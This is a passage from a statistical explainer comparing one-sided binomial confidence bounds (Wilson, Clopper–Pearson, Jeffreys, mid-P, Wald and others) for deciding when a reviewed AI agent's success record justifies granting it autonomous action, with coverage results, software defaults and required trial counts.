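Its smaller root is the lower bound and its larger root the upper one. In terms of successes and failures, the smaller root is

L = [ s + z²/2 − z · √( sf/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²).

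The midpoint between the two roots is (s + z²/2)/(n + z²). Agresti and Coull point out that this is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half, as if there were z² extra trials, half of them successes. At one-sided 95%, z² is 2.7, so for 20 successes in 20 trials the midpoint is 0.940, while the observed rate is 1.

They also turned this observation into a simpler method, now called the Agresti–Coull bound, which adds z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures to the record and then applies the Wald formula. For two-sided 95% intervals, z² is close to 4, so the version taught in classrooms adds two successes and two failures. A one-sided 95% bound needs only 1.35 of each. For 20 successes out of 20, adding 1.35 of each gives a bound of 0.859, while adding two of each and subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives 0.824. Brown and colleagues show that the Agresti–Coull interval always contains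 the Wilson interval, so the Agresti–Coull bound is never above the Wilson bound.

### Where the Wilson bound changes from lenient to strict

After a clean record, f is 0, the square root in the Wilson formula is z/2, and the bound simplifies to

L = n/(n + z²).

For 20 successes in 20 trials at 95% confidence, the Wilson lower bound is 20/22.71, or 0.881, which is higher than the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.861. The Wilson bound is therefore too lenient here, though not at every confidence level.

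When n is large and no trial fails, the Wilson upper limit on the failure rate is about z²/n. An agent with exactly this failure rate has probability (1 − z²/n)ⁿ, or about e^(−z²), of completing n trials without a failure. For an accurate 95% bound, this probability would be 5%.

| Stated confidence | Wilson's limit on the failure rate, times n | Clopper–Pearson's limit, times n | Promised error rate | Wilson's error rate |
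|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 2.30 | 10% | 19% |
| 95% | 2.71 | 3.00 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 97.5% | 3.84 | 3.69 | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 5.41 | 4.61 | 1% | 0.45% |
| 99.9% | 9.55 | 6.91 | 0.1% | 0.007% |

After a clean record, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson limits are equal at a confidence level of about 96.9%. The Wilson bound is too lenient below that level and too strict above it. At 99.9%, an agent needs about 38% more clean trials to meet a given failure limit under Wilson than under Clopper–Pearson.

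The number of failures in a series of trials cannot fall below zero, but a normal curve centred on the expected number has a tail that continues past zero. The area of that tail shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2) as z grows, while the actual chance of no failures shrinks much faster, like e^(−z²). At high confidence levels, the normal curve therefore overstates the chance that a bad agent produces a clean record. The moment-matched bound understates this chance, because its error rate of e^(−(1 + z)) shrinks too slowly.

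In shorter records, the crossover between the Wilson and exact bounds occurs at a higher confidence level. With 20 clean trials it is at about 98.4%, and at the 97.5% level the Wilson bound is stricter than the exact bound only with 46 or more clean trials. Failures reduce the discrepancy but don't remove it. With one failure in a long record, the Wilson error rates are 6.2% at the 95% level and 0.57% at the 99% level, compared with nominal rates of 5% and 1%.

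These figures describe an agent whose true rate equals the bound for its record, where errors are most likely. At other rates the bound can be more cautious. In Liu and Kott's calculations for lower bounds with 30 trials, the Wilson bound tends to have more than 95% coverage at high success rates.

### The Jeffreys bound and mid-P

The Jeffreys bound replaces the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. After s successes and f failures,

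L = the α-quantile of Beta(s + ½, f + ½).

The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent results whether one works with success rates or log-odds. Its density is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which rises steeply near 0 and 1. Before any trials, it assigns 14% probability to success rates above 95%, compared with 5% under the uniform prior. A record with no failures therefore yields a higher bound than it would under the uniform prior. For 20 out of 20 the Jeffreys bound is 0.910, and for long records with no failures it is about 1 − 1.92/n, compared with 1 − 3/n under the rule of three.

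The Jeffreys bound also has a justification that doesn't involve a prior. The Clopper–Pearson equation counts the full probability of the observed record when it asks for a result "at least as good". If one counted only results strictly better than the observed one, the bound would be the α-quantile of Beta(s + 1, f) instead of Beta(s, f + 1). The mid-P bound is a compromise that counts half the probability of the observed record:

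P(S > s) + ½ · P(S = s) = α.

Brown and colleagues show that the average of the two Beta quantiles approximates the mid-P bound and is close to the Jeffreys bound. The Jeffreys bound is the same quantile of Beta(s + ½, f + ½), whose parameters are halfway between those of the other two distributions. They therefore regard it as a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the fact that successes come in whole numbers. For 97 successes in 100 trials, the mid-P bound is 0.930 and the Jeffreys bound is 0.931.

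The averaging argument does not work for a record with no failures, because Beta(s + 1, f) is not a proper distribution when f is 0. Liu and Kott, who use the averaging formula, substitute the Clopper–Pearson bound in this case. The mid-P equation can still be solved. It reduces to ½pⁿ = α, so the bound is (2α)^(1/n), or 0.891 for 20 trials. This equals the Clopper–Pearson bound at 90% confidence and is well below the Jeffreys bound of 0.910.

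Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too high for a record with no failures and propose a modified version that uses the Clopper–Pearson limit there. In their tables of two-sided 95% intervals, this lowers the limit for 20 successes in 20 trials from 0.883 to 0.832. In a one-sided 95% gate, the same modification would lower the bound from 0.910 to 0.861. Anyone who uses "the Jeffreys bound" in a gate should therefore specify which version they mean, since the two differ most for the records on which a new agent is likely to be judged.

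### Twenty successes in 20 trials

All bounds in the table are one-sided, at 95% confidence. The third column gives the chance that an agent whose true rate equals the bound would complete 20 trials without a failure. If a method has at least 95% coverage, this chance should be at most 5%.

| Bound | 20 of 20 | Chance of a clean record at that rate | 97 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull | 0.859 | 4.8% | 0.925 |
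| Clopper–Pearson | 0.861 | 5.0% | 0.924 |
| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 0.867 | 5.8% | 0.925 |
| Wilson | 0.881 | 7.9% | 0.927 |
| Moment-matched normal, uniform prior | 0.883 | 8.3% | 0.929 |
| Mid-P | 0.891 | 10% | 0.930 |
| Jeffreys | 0.910 | 15% | 0.931 |
| Wald | 1.000 | 100% | 0.942 |

The uniform-prior quantile is slightly above Clopper–Pearson because the prior adds one imaginary success, which acts as a twenty-first clean trial. Wilson and the moment-matched bound are higher because, at this confidence level, their normal curves underestimate the chance that a worse agent would produce a clean record. Agresti–Coull also uses a normal curve, but the failures it adds lower the bound by more than the curve's error raises it. Mid-P is higher by design because it counts only half the probability of the clean record. Wald is highest because it treats an observed failure rate of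 zero as proof that the agent never fails.

The Jeffreys bound of 0.910 is the exact quantile of its posterior, and it exceeds the moment-matched bound only because the two use different priors. With the Jeffreys prior, the moment-matched bound would be 0.923, which is again too high. But an operator who replaces the original moment-matched bound with the exact Jeffreys quantile also changes the prior, which makes the gate more lenient.

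The bounds other than Wald lie within 0.007 of each other after 97 successes in 100 trials, compared with 0.051 after 20 successes in 20 trials. The choice of method matters most when there are few trials and few or no failures.

The order changes on the withdrawal side of the gate, which uses a lower limit on the failure rate. For 3 failures in 100 trials, the 95% limit is 0.8% with Clopper–Pearson, 1.1% with Jeffreys, 1.2% with Wilson and 1.4% with a uniform prior. Clopper–Pearson now uses the 5% quantile of Beta(f, s + 1), so its imaginary trial is a success instead of a failure. It requires strong evidence for any change of status, so the gate is slow both to grant autonomy and to withdraw it. If the gate withdraws autonomy when the limit exceeds 1%, the agent keeps its autonomy under Clopper–Pearson and loses it under the other three. The moment-matched shortcut also gives a limit of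 0.8%, by coincidence.

### Getting a one-sided bound from software

In SciPy, a widely used Python library, the user first runs SciPy's *binomtest* on the record and then calls SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* on the result. The second function sets the confidence level and the method, but the option for a one-sided bound belongs to the first, where it is easy to miss. The correct call for the running example is

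`binomtest(20, 20, alternative='greater').proportion_ci(0.95, method='exact').low`

which gives the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.861. Replacing `'exact'` with `'wilson'` gives 0.881. A third method, `'wilsoncc'`, adds a continuity correction and gives 0.840, which is stricter than Clopper–Pearson. The source code of SciPy shows what the `'greater'` option does. It assigns all of α to the lower side, whereas the default assigns half to each side. The option `'less'` produces an upper bound and sets the lower one to 0, so a gate that used it by mistake would never open.

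The usual mistake is to leave out `alternative='greater'`, which gives a 97.5% lower bound, or 0.832 for 20 out of 20. Either adding that argument or asking for a two-sided 90% interval fixes this. Doing both, with `'greater'` and a level of 0.90, gives a 90% bound of 0.891, which makes the gate too lenient.

SciPy's interval function has no Jeffreys method, but the Beta quantile function in the same library covers every posterior bound:

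- Jeffreys: `beta.ppf(0.05, s + 0.5, f + 0.5)`
- Uniform prior: `beta.ppf(0.05, s + 1, f + 1)`
- Clopper–Pearson, if s is at least 1: `beta.ppf(0.05, s, f + 1)`

When a record is clean, the two-sided interval extends to 1 and cannot be wrong at the upper end, so reserving half of α for that end seems wasteful. According to the documentation of statsmodels, another Python library, its Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals make no adjustment for this case. An adjustment would be risky for someone who uses both ends. In an example from the MIT notes, a 99% interval for 20 trials, giving all of α to one side only when there are no successes lowers the coverage to 98.7% at some true rates. A gate that grants autonomy uses only the lower end, so it can give that end all of α for every record.

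Other defaults are more dangerous. The interval function in statsmodels uses the Wald method by default. In Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, *binom_conf_interval* defaults to the Wilson method but with a confidence level of 68.3%, the "one sigma" of physics. In R, mosaic's *binom.test* offers a choice of methods and a one-sided option but is two-sided by default. Pruim's R function *wilson.ci* is misleadingly named because it adds two successes and two failures and then applies the Wald formula.

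| Function, with default settings | Lower end for 20 of 20 | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| *binomtest* with *proportion_ci* (SciPy) | 0.832 | Clopper–Pearson at 97.5% |
| *proportion_confint* (statsmodels) | 1.000 | Wald |
| *binom_conf_interval* (Astropy) | 0.952 | Wilson at 84% |
| *wilson.ci* (Pruim) | 0.806 | Wald at 97.5% after adding two successes and two failures |

If the gate requires a success rate of 0.95, the default settings of statsmodels and Astropy would both open it after 20 clean trials, although the Clopper–Pearson bound is only 0.861. A quick safeguard is to run new code on this record and compare the result with the one-sided values above before connecting the code to a gate.

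## How often is each bound wrong?

Brown and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of binomial intervals for many combinations of true rate and sample size. In one example from industrial quality control, 0.5% of items are defective. The two-sided 95% Wald interval then has 94.5% coverage with a sample of 591 items and 79.2% with 592.

The same figures apply to an agent with a true success rate of 99.5%, and the drop in coverage comes from the case where the agent fails exactly once. With one failure in 591 trials, the Wald interval for the failure rate ends at 0.5006%, just above the true rate of 0.5%. With one failure in 592 trials, it ends at 0.4997% and excludes the true rate. The probability of exactly one failure in 592 trials is 15.3%, which is the size of the drop.

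At 592 trials, the interval misses the true success rate 20.8% of the time, nearly always by being too high. The agent has at most one failure 20.4% of the time, which puts the lower bound above its true success rate. A gate that used only the lower bound would therefore have an error rate of 20.4% instead of the expected 2.5%.

As trials are added, coverage climbs back to 94.8% at 953 trials, then falls to 85.2% at 954, when the bound also becomes wrong for records with two failures. Further drops follow at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876 trials, each smaller than the last.

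The Wald interval's coverage can fall short even when the textbook conditions for using it are met. Brown and colleagues prove that when both outcomes have an expected count of at least 5, the lowest coverage of a 95% interval is at most 87.5% in the limit of large samples. Raising the minimum count to 10 raises that figure only to 92.6%. Coverage can also fall short at rates far from 0 and 1. At a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 trials but 91.9% with 40. With 20 trials, the coverage of the 99% interval is below 99% at every true rate and averages 88.3%.

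### Why two-sided results do not carry over to a gate

Coverage jumps because counts are whole numbers, and skewness shifts the level around which it jumps. The jumps matter more in a two-sided interval, but Brown and colleagues, citing a 1982 study by Hall, note that skewness can cause the larger error in a one-sided bound.

Errors from skewness at the two ends of an interval mostly cancel when added together. The total error of a two-sided interval therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials, while the error at each end shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the error takes about twice as many trials for a two-sided interval and about four times as many for a single bound.

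Hall's correction, from the section on the normal approximation, removes the error from skewness by adding (z²/3 + 1/6)(1 − 2p̂)/n to the Wald lower bound. Apart from smaller terms, other bounds also equal the Wald bound plus some multiple of (1 − 2p̂)/n, so we can compare them by that multiple. For a good agent, 1 − 2p̂ is negative, so a larger multiple means a lower, more cautious bound.

| Bound | Multiple at 95% | Multiple at 99% |
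|---|---|---|
| Needed to remove the error | 1.07 | 1.97 |
| Wald | 0 | 0 |
| Moment-matched normal, uniform prior | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wilson | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 1.57 | 2.47 |

The Jeffreys bound lies exactly as many posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean as its confidence level requires. The Wilson bound overcorrects, so for a good agent it tends to fall below the true success rate more often than its stated confidence level.

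The moment-matched shortcut is almost right at 95%, even though it always lies above the exact quantile of its own posterior at that level, because two errors offset each other. The uniform prior pulls the bound down by more than good coverage requires, and the normal approximation pushes it back up. But the multiple of 1.00 comes entirely from the prior and stays the same at every confidence level, while the multiple needed grows with z². At 99%, the shortcut makes only about half the necessary correction.

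Theory also supports the Jeffreys prior. In a comment printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues, the statistician Malay Ghosh points out that it is the only prior that makes one-sided credible and confidence bounds agree to this order. Strictly, the result applies to continuous data. For success counts, it describes the level around which coverage jumps, and the jumps can be large.

### Lower bounds with 30 trials

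Liu and Kott calculated the coverage of ten methods for one-sided 95% bounds with 30 trials, at 999 true rates from 0.001 to 0.999. Three of the methods correct for skewness: Hall's; a more detailed correction that Cai published in *One-sided confidence intervals in discrete distributions* (2005); and the Kott–Liu bound, their modification of Hall's.

Every method in the comparison has 100% coverage when the true rate is close enough to 1, because no possible record gives a bound that high. Just below that region, coverage can drop sharply. With 30 trials, a clean record has a probability of 5% when the true rate is 0.905, and a higher probability when the true rate is above that. If a method's bound after a clean record exceeds a true rate in this range, the method is wrong more than 5% of the time at that rate. If it doesn't, the method is never wrong at that rate, because a clean record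 gives the highest bound. Coverage at true rates above 0.905 is therefore either below 95% or exactly 100%.

Clopper–Pearson is conservative and has 100% coverage at success rates of 0.905 and above. Wilson has less excess coverage at high success rates. Coverage for Jeffreys and Hall has deep dips at success rates near 1. Liu and Kott prefer the Cai and Kott–Liu bounds overall, and count mid-P among the better methods for rates above 80%. They report a minimum coverage of 88% for Cai and 90.1% for Kott–Liu, both just before the region of 100% coverage. Coverage calculated at the very edge of the dip is 87% for Cai and 89% for Kott–Liu.

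None of the coverage studies described here, including this comparison, tests the moment-matched normal bound. The closest evidence is a remark by Brown and colleagues that a textbook's simple normal approximation to the Jeffreys limits is too inaccurate unless n·p̂(1 − p̂) is rather large. That quantity is zero when the record has no failures.

With a uniform prior and 30 successes in 30 trials, the posterior is Beta(31, 1), which has a mean of 0.969 and a standard deviation of 0.030, so the normal approximation gives a 95% lower bound of 0.919. An agent whose true success rate is just below 0.919 completes 30 trials without a failure 7.9% of the time, and the bound is then too high. With one failure, the bound is only 0.868, which is below the true rate, so the bound is too high only when there are no failures. Coverage at this true rate is therefore 92.1%.

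Coverage also falls to about 92% just below 0.868 and 0.823, the bounds for one and two failures. It recovers between drops, and is above 98% at a true rate of 0.87, for example.

The next table applies the same calculation to each bound. It shows the lowest coverage for 30 trials at any true rate above 80% and, for the 95% level, the true rate at which that minimum occurs.

| Bound | Lowest coverage, 95% level | Just below a true rate of | Lowest coverage, 99% level |
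|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 95.0% | 0.905 | 99.0% |
| Agresti–Coull | 94.2% | 0.810 | 99.7% |
| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 94.2% | 0.811 | 98.8% |
| Wilson | 92.5% | 0.917 | 99.3% |
| Moment-matched normal, uniform prior | 92.0% | 0.868 | 96.0% |
| Mid-P | 90.0% | 0.926 | 98.0% |
| Kott–Liu | 89.1% | 0.929 | 98.5% |
| Cai | 86.9% | 0.935 | 97.2% |
| Jeffreys | 85.1% | 0.938 | 96.3% |
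| Hall | 66.3% | 0.964 | 87.0% |
| Wald | near 0% | 1 | near 0% |

At the 95% level, the normal approximation does about as well as the Wilson bound and better than several bounds with a stronger theoretical basis. With few trials, though, it can be wrong about 8% of the time instead of the stated 5%. At the 99% level, the Wilson bound's error rate stays within the stated 1%, while the normal approximation is wrong up to 4% of the time.

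The skewness corrections are too small after a run with no failures, so they perform worst in the case that matters most for a safety gate. After 30 successes in 30 trials, Hall's lower bound is 0.964, but an agent with a true success rate of 0.964 has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all 30.

Liu and Kott suggest never letting a lower bound exceed α^(1/n), the Clopper–Pearson bound for a record with no failures. With 30 trials at 95%, this caps every bound at 0.905. The cap raises the lowest coverage of the Jeffreys bound from 85.1% to 89.9%, and of the Hall bound from 66.3% to 89.4%. The shortcut's lowest coverage stays at 92.0% because it comes from records with one failure.

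Applying the exact bound only to records with no failures, as the comparison does for Wald, can give a perfect record a lower bound than a record with one failure. In 30 trials, 30 successes then give a bound of 0.905, while 29 give 0.912, so an agent with one failure could pass a gate that an agent with none would not. Using the exact bound as a cap on every record avoids this.

Results for lower bounds at small true rates apply to the withdrawal side of the gate, which concerns the failure rate, and the tendencies there are different. Liu and Kott find that the Wilson bound covers the true rate too rarely and that mid-P's coverage drops sharply at some rates near 0. An agent that fails slightly less than 0.75% of the time has a 20% chance of at least one failure in 30 trials, and a single failure puts the 95% Wilson lower bound at 0.75%, above the true rate. The bound is therefore wrong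 four times as often as it should be. This rarely matters in practice, since few operators would withdraw autonomy over a failure rate of 0.75%, but with longer records the same error occurs at even lower rates. An operator who sets a very strict withdrawal threshold should not rely on the Wilson bound.

### The experiment on language-model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues studied interval coverage for benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and, for each one, simulated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this experiment of 80,000 simulated evaluations five times, and computed two-sided intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

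The normal (Wald) interval covered the true rate less often than its stated level at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval covered it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed answers, also did poorly. Coverage was close to the stated level for Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, and above it for Clopper–Pearson intervals.

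The simulation is good evidence against the Wald interval, but it could hardly have counted against the Bayesian one, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes as its prior. Probability theory guarantees that credible intervals with a matching prior have their stated coverage on average, whatever the number of questions.

Coverage is also worse for true rates near 1 than the average over all true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contains a true rate of 95% only 87.7% of the time. Coverage falls to 63.3% at a true rate of 99%, because there is a 37% chance of a perfect score, which gives a zero-width interval at 100%.

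For one-sided bounds, averaging can hide the error completely. In the same experiment with 30 trials, the moment-matched 95% lower bound would have coverage slightly above 95% when averaged over all true rates. The bound is too high for good agents and too low for bad ones, and these errors offset each other because a uniform distribution contains equal numbers of both. A bound that is too low for bad agents doesn't help a gate, since they would fail anyway.

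Bowyer and colleagues address part of this in an appendix, where they keep the uniform prior for the analysis but draw the true rates from other distributions, which represent models that people expect to do well or badly. They report that the Bayesian intervals generally cover no worse than the normal ones and often better, especially with few questions. That supports replacing the normal (Wald) interval. But beating it is a low standard for a gate, because its coverage is so poor when the true rate is near 1 that a better method can still be wrong far too often.

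### Guaranteed or average coverage

The best bound depends on whether "95%" means coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, or coverage close to 95%, sometimes a little above and sometimes a little below. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, call the first the traditional definition of a confidence interval.

Brown and colleagues take the second view, and several statisticians objected in the comments published with their paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little. Some exact two-sided intervals, which guarantee at least the stated coverage, are shorter than Clopper–Pearson, and in Corcoran and Mehta's calculations with 25 trials these were only slightly longer than the approximate ones.

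Brown and colleagues replied that these intervals can be 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals, which they don't consider negligible. Their main argument is that most models only approximate reality, so most confidence levels are approximate too, and insisting on a strict minimum for one problem is inconsistent. They concede that the binomial model is something of a special case, because it holds very precisely in some applications.

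In a later theoretical paper, *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) show that the coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals fluctuates around the stated level, while that of the Agresti–Coull interval is somewhat higher and more nearly conservative. This supports their recommendations for someone estimating an unknown proportion with no particular interest in any part of the range.

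For a gate with a required rate of 95% or 99%, coverage near 1 matters most. This undercuts one defence of average coverage, which Thulin discusses in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, that the worst coverage tends to occur near 0 and 1, where it may be of little interest. Larger samples don't remove the problem. For true rates between 1% and 99% and 250 trials, Thulin finds a minimum coverage of about 88% for the two-sided 95% Jeffreys interval and 93% for Wilson. Even with 2,000 trials, neither has a minimum above 94%.

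An operator who thinks approving a bad agent is much worse than holding back a good one also has a reason to want the guarantee, at least if the trials are independent and representative.

The shorter exact intervals are of no use to a gate that uses only a lower bound, because they save length by dividing the permitted error unevenly between two ends. Thulin and Zwanzig, in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests*, also show that with several popular methods of this kind, lowering the confidence level does not always shorten the interval. They prove that Clopper–Pearson is optimal among intervals without this defect.

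No lower bound that rises with the number of successes can exceed the Clopper–Pearson bound if it is guaranteed to be wrong with probability at most α. Suppose such a bound is above p after s successes. It is then also above p after any larger number of successes, so when the true rate is p, it is wrong with probability at least P(S ≥ s). The guarantee therefore requires P(S ≥ s) ≤ α. This probability increases with p and equals α when p is the Clopper–Pearson bound, so p cannot be above that bound.

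The guarantee makes the Clopper–Pearson bound only slightly looser when there are many trials. Thulin measures this looseness by the average distance between the bound and the true rate. For a one-sided bound, that distance is about 1/(2n) greater with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys or Cai, or half a percentage point with 100 trials. For a two-sided interval, the extra length is about 1/n. An operator who wants a two-sided 95% interval with an average length of 0.05 needs about 40 more trials with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys. At a true rate of 5% or 95%, Clopper–Pearson needs a total of 329 trials.

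The same formulas give the number of trials a gate needs. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 97% and the operator wants the 95% lower bound to be, on average, two percentage points below it. This takes about 330 trials with Clopper–Pearson and about 290 with Jeffreys. Clopper–Pearson's coverage guarantee therefore requires about 40 (14%) more reviewed actions.

Making an approximate method strict enough to meet the guarantee saves no trials compared with Clopper–Pearson. In Thulin's example, a two-sided Jeffreys interval with between 1,000 and 1,500 trials reaches a minimum coverage of 95% only when α is lowered from 0.05 to about 0.04. At a true rate of one half and a target length of 0.04, the adjusted interval needs about 186 more trials than Clopper–Pearson.

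## How does the choice of bound change the decision to allow autonomous action?

The simplest decision for a gate is when to stop reviewing an agent that has not failed yet. Every lower bound except Wald rises as the agent completes more trials without a failure, and the gate allows autonomous action once the bound reaches the required success rate. The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed under each bound.

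| Bound | Required rate 95%, at 95% confidence | Required rate 95%, at 99.9% confidence | Required rate 99%, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moment-matched normal, uniform prior | 51 | 80 | 330 |
| Wilson | 52 | 182 | 536 |
| Jeffreys | 38 | 106 | 330 |
| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 58 | 134 | 458 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 59 | 135 | 459 |

A Wald gate opens after a single success, whatever threshold and confidence level the operator sets. The trial counts required by the other bounds lie within 21 of each other at 95% confidence, but range from 80 to 182 at 99.9%. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% adds 76 trials under Clopper–Pearson and 130 under Wilson, but only 29 under the moment-matched normal bound, because its tail is too thin at high confidence levels.

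### Where the counts come from

For Clopper–Pearson, the bound after n clean trials is α^(1/n). Setting it equal to the required rate r and solving for n gives

n = ln α / ln r.

With α = 0.05 and r = 0.95, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the gate opens at 59 trials. The posterior quantile with a uniform prior has n + 1 in place of n, so it needs only 58.

The Wilson bound is n/(n + z²), which reaches r when

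n = z² · r/(1 − r).

At 95% confidence z² is 2.706, and r/(1 − r) is 19, so n is 51.4 and the count is 52.

For the moment-matched bound, the posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1). The mean failure rate is 1/(n + 2), and the standard deviation is the same number times √((n + 1)/(n + 3)). The gate opens when the mean plus z standard deviations is at most 1 − r, which means

n + 2 ≥ [1 + z · √((n + 1)/(n + 3))] / (1 − r).

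With z = 1.6449, the right-hand side is 52.3 for n near 50. The left-hand side is 52 after 50 trials, which is just too small, and 53 after 51 trials, which is enough.

Calculating the Jeffreys count usually requires software, but after a record with no failures, a printed table of Student's t distribution is enough. The failure rate then has the same distribution as T²/(T² + ν), where T follows Student's t with ν = 2n + 1 degrees of freedom and n is the number of trials. It exceeds 5% when |T| exceeds √(ν/19). For 38 trials, ν is 77 and √(ν/19) is 2.013. |T| exceeds 1.991 with 5% probability, so it exceeds 2.013 with less than 5% probability, and 38 trials are enough. For 37 trials, √(ν/19) is 1.987 and the table value is 1.992, so 37 trials are one too few.

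Looney and McCracken, in *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, describe a medical case in which the choice of bound could change the decision. A dentist tested whether three dental devices interfere with a neurostimulator and saw no failure in 70 trials. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3.7% under Wilson and 4.2% under Clopper–Pearson. Someone who tolerates a failure rate of 4% would therefore approve the devices under Wilson, but would ask for four more trials without a failure under Clopper–Pearson. A neurostimulator that fails 4% of the time gets through 70 trials without a failure 5.7% of the time, so the evidence falls slightly short of 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 4%. Looney and McCracken prefer Clopper–Pearson when no failures are observed, partly because simple formulas give both the limit and the required sample size.

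### False approvals in a single check

Suppose the operator fixes the length of the test in advance and checks the record once, at the end. An agent with true success rate p passes a clean test of n trials with probability pⁿ. Among agents that fall short of the required rate, the ones just below it pass most often, so an agent exactly at that rate gives the worst case:

| Bound | Required 95%, stated error 5% | Required 95%, stated error 0.1% | Required 99%, stated error 1% |
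|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Moment-matched normal, uniform prior | 7.3% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Wilson | 6.9% | 0.009% | 0.46% |
| Jeffreys | 14% | 0.44% | 3.6% |
| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 5.1% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 4.8% | 0.098% | 0.99% |

At 95% confidence, the moment-matched bound does less harm than the Jeffreys bound. At 99.9%, it passes 17 in every 1,000 agents that are just short of the required rate, when the operator expected it to pass one. The Wilson bound is too strict at this level and wrongly approves fewer than one in 10,000.

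Agents far below the required rate rarely pass under any bound but Wald. An agent with a true rate of 90% has a 0.5% chance of completing 51 trials without a failure and a 0.2% chance of completing 59. At 95% confidence, the moment-matched bound therefore adds little risk for an operator who worries only about such agents. The extra false approvals are mostly agents just below the required rate, with true rates of 93% or 94%, and how much they matter depends on how much harm a failure does. All these figures assume that the operator checks the record once. Checking after every trial leads to more false approvals.

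### What caution costs

A longer clean test also holds back more good agents. An agent that is right 99% of the time passes the 51-trial test with probability 0.60 and the 59-trial test with probability 0.55. Replacing the moment-matched bound with Clopper–Pearson therefore requires eight more reviewed actions and lowers this agent's chance of passing by five percentage points, but it also reduces the false-approval probability at the required rate from 7.3% to 4.8%.

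The trade-off is harsher at 99.9% confidence, where the same 99% agent passes with probability 0.45 under the moment-matched bound, 0.26 under Clopper–Pearson and 0.16 under Wilson. The moment-matched gate at a stated 99.9% behaves roughly like an exact gate at 98.3%. If an operator finds 0.26 too low, openly choosing a lower confidence level is better than getting the same leniency from a bad approximation.

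Most of the cost comes from insisting on a clean record, and a longer test that allows some failures reduces it. Under Clopper–Pearson, a test of n trials may allow one failure if an agent at the required rate would have at most one failure no more than 5% of the time. For a required rate of 95% that means

0.95ⁿ + n · 0.05 · 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The left-hand side is 5.2% for 92 trials and just under 5% for 93, so 93 is the shortest such test. The same calculation gives the longer plans in the table, all for a required rate of 95% at 95% confidence.

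| Failures allowed | Trials under Clopper–Pearson | Chance that a 99% agent passes the Clopper–Pearson test | Trials under the moment-matched normal bound | Chance that a 95% agent passes the moment-matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 51 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 84 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 114 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 143 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% | 198 | 6.6% |

The numbers of trials required under the two bounds differ by eight to ten in every row. Allowing two failures instead of none requires 65 more trials under Clopper–Pearson and raises the good agent's chance of passing from 55% to 87%. If an operator can do the extra reviews, the number of allowed failures affects a good agent's chance of passing much more than the choice between these bounds does.

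The operator has to pick a row before the test starts. If the operator extends a 59-trial test to 93 trials because the agent failed once, the agent gets a second chance to pass and the 5% limit no longer holds.

Adding a few trials can also make a test worse. From 59 to 92 trials, Clopper–Pearson allows no failures, so each extra trial just gives a good agent another opportunity to fail. Its chance of passing drops from 55% at 59 trials to 40% at 92, then jumps to 76% at 93. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, found the same sawtooth pattern in the tests behind the Clopper–Pearson and Wilson bounds. They recommend searching upward from a small sample size and choosing the first that meets the requirements, because other searches may give a larger sample than necessary.

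They also give an approximate formula for the length of a test. If the agent's true rate is p and the operator wants it to pass 80% of the time, then

n ≈ [ z · √(r(1 − r)) + 0.842 · √(p(1 − p)) ]² / (p − r)².

For an agent with a true rate of 99% and a required rate of 95%, the formula gives 122 trials, close to the exact answer of 124. For an agent with a true rate of 97%, it gives about 630. The squared difference between the two rates, in the denominator, has the largest effect on the result, so the operator needs the most trials to assess agents whose rates are close to the required rate.

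At the 95% level, the Wilson bound requires 52 trials and the exact bound requires 59, but Krishnamoorthy and Peng show that this saving comes entirely from a higher error rate. When they held the one-sided Wilson test's false approval rate to at most 5%, it needed as many trials as the exact test in every case they tabulated. In their plots, the Wilson test was more likely than the exact test to pass a good candidate only at sample sizes where its false approval rate exceeded 5%.

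### When the bounds agree

After 450 successes in 500 trials, the 95% lower bound is 0.878 under Wald, 0.876 under Wilson and 0.875 under Clopper–Pearson. An operator who requires an 85% success rate would open the gate under all three, and one who requires 90% would keep it closed. The choice of bound would change the decision only if the required rate were between about 87.5% and 87.8%.

With 500 trials and a required success rate of 85%, the Wald and moment-matched bounds allow 62 failures, while the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson bounds allow 61. With a required rate of 99%, the Wald bound allows two failures in 500 trials, and all the other bounds in the tables allow one. With that extra failure allowed, an agent whose true success rate is exactly 99% passes the Wald test 12% of the time.

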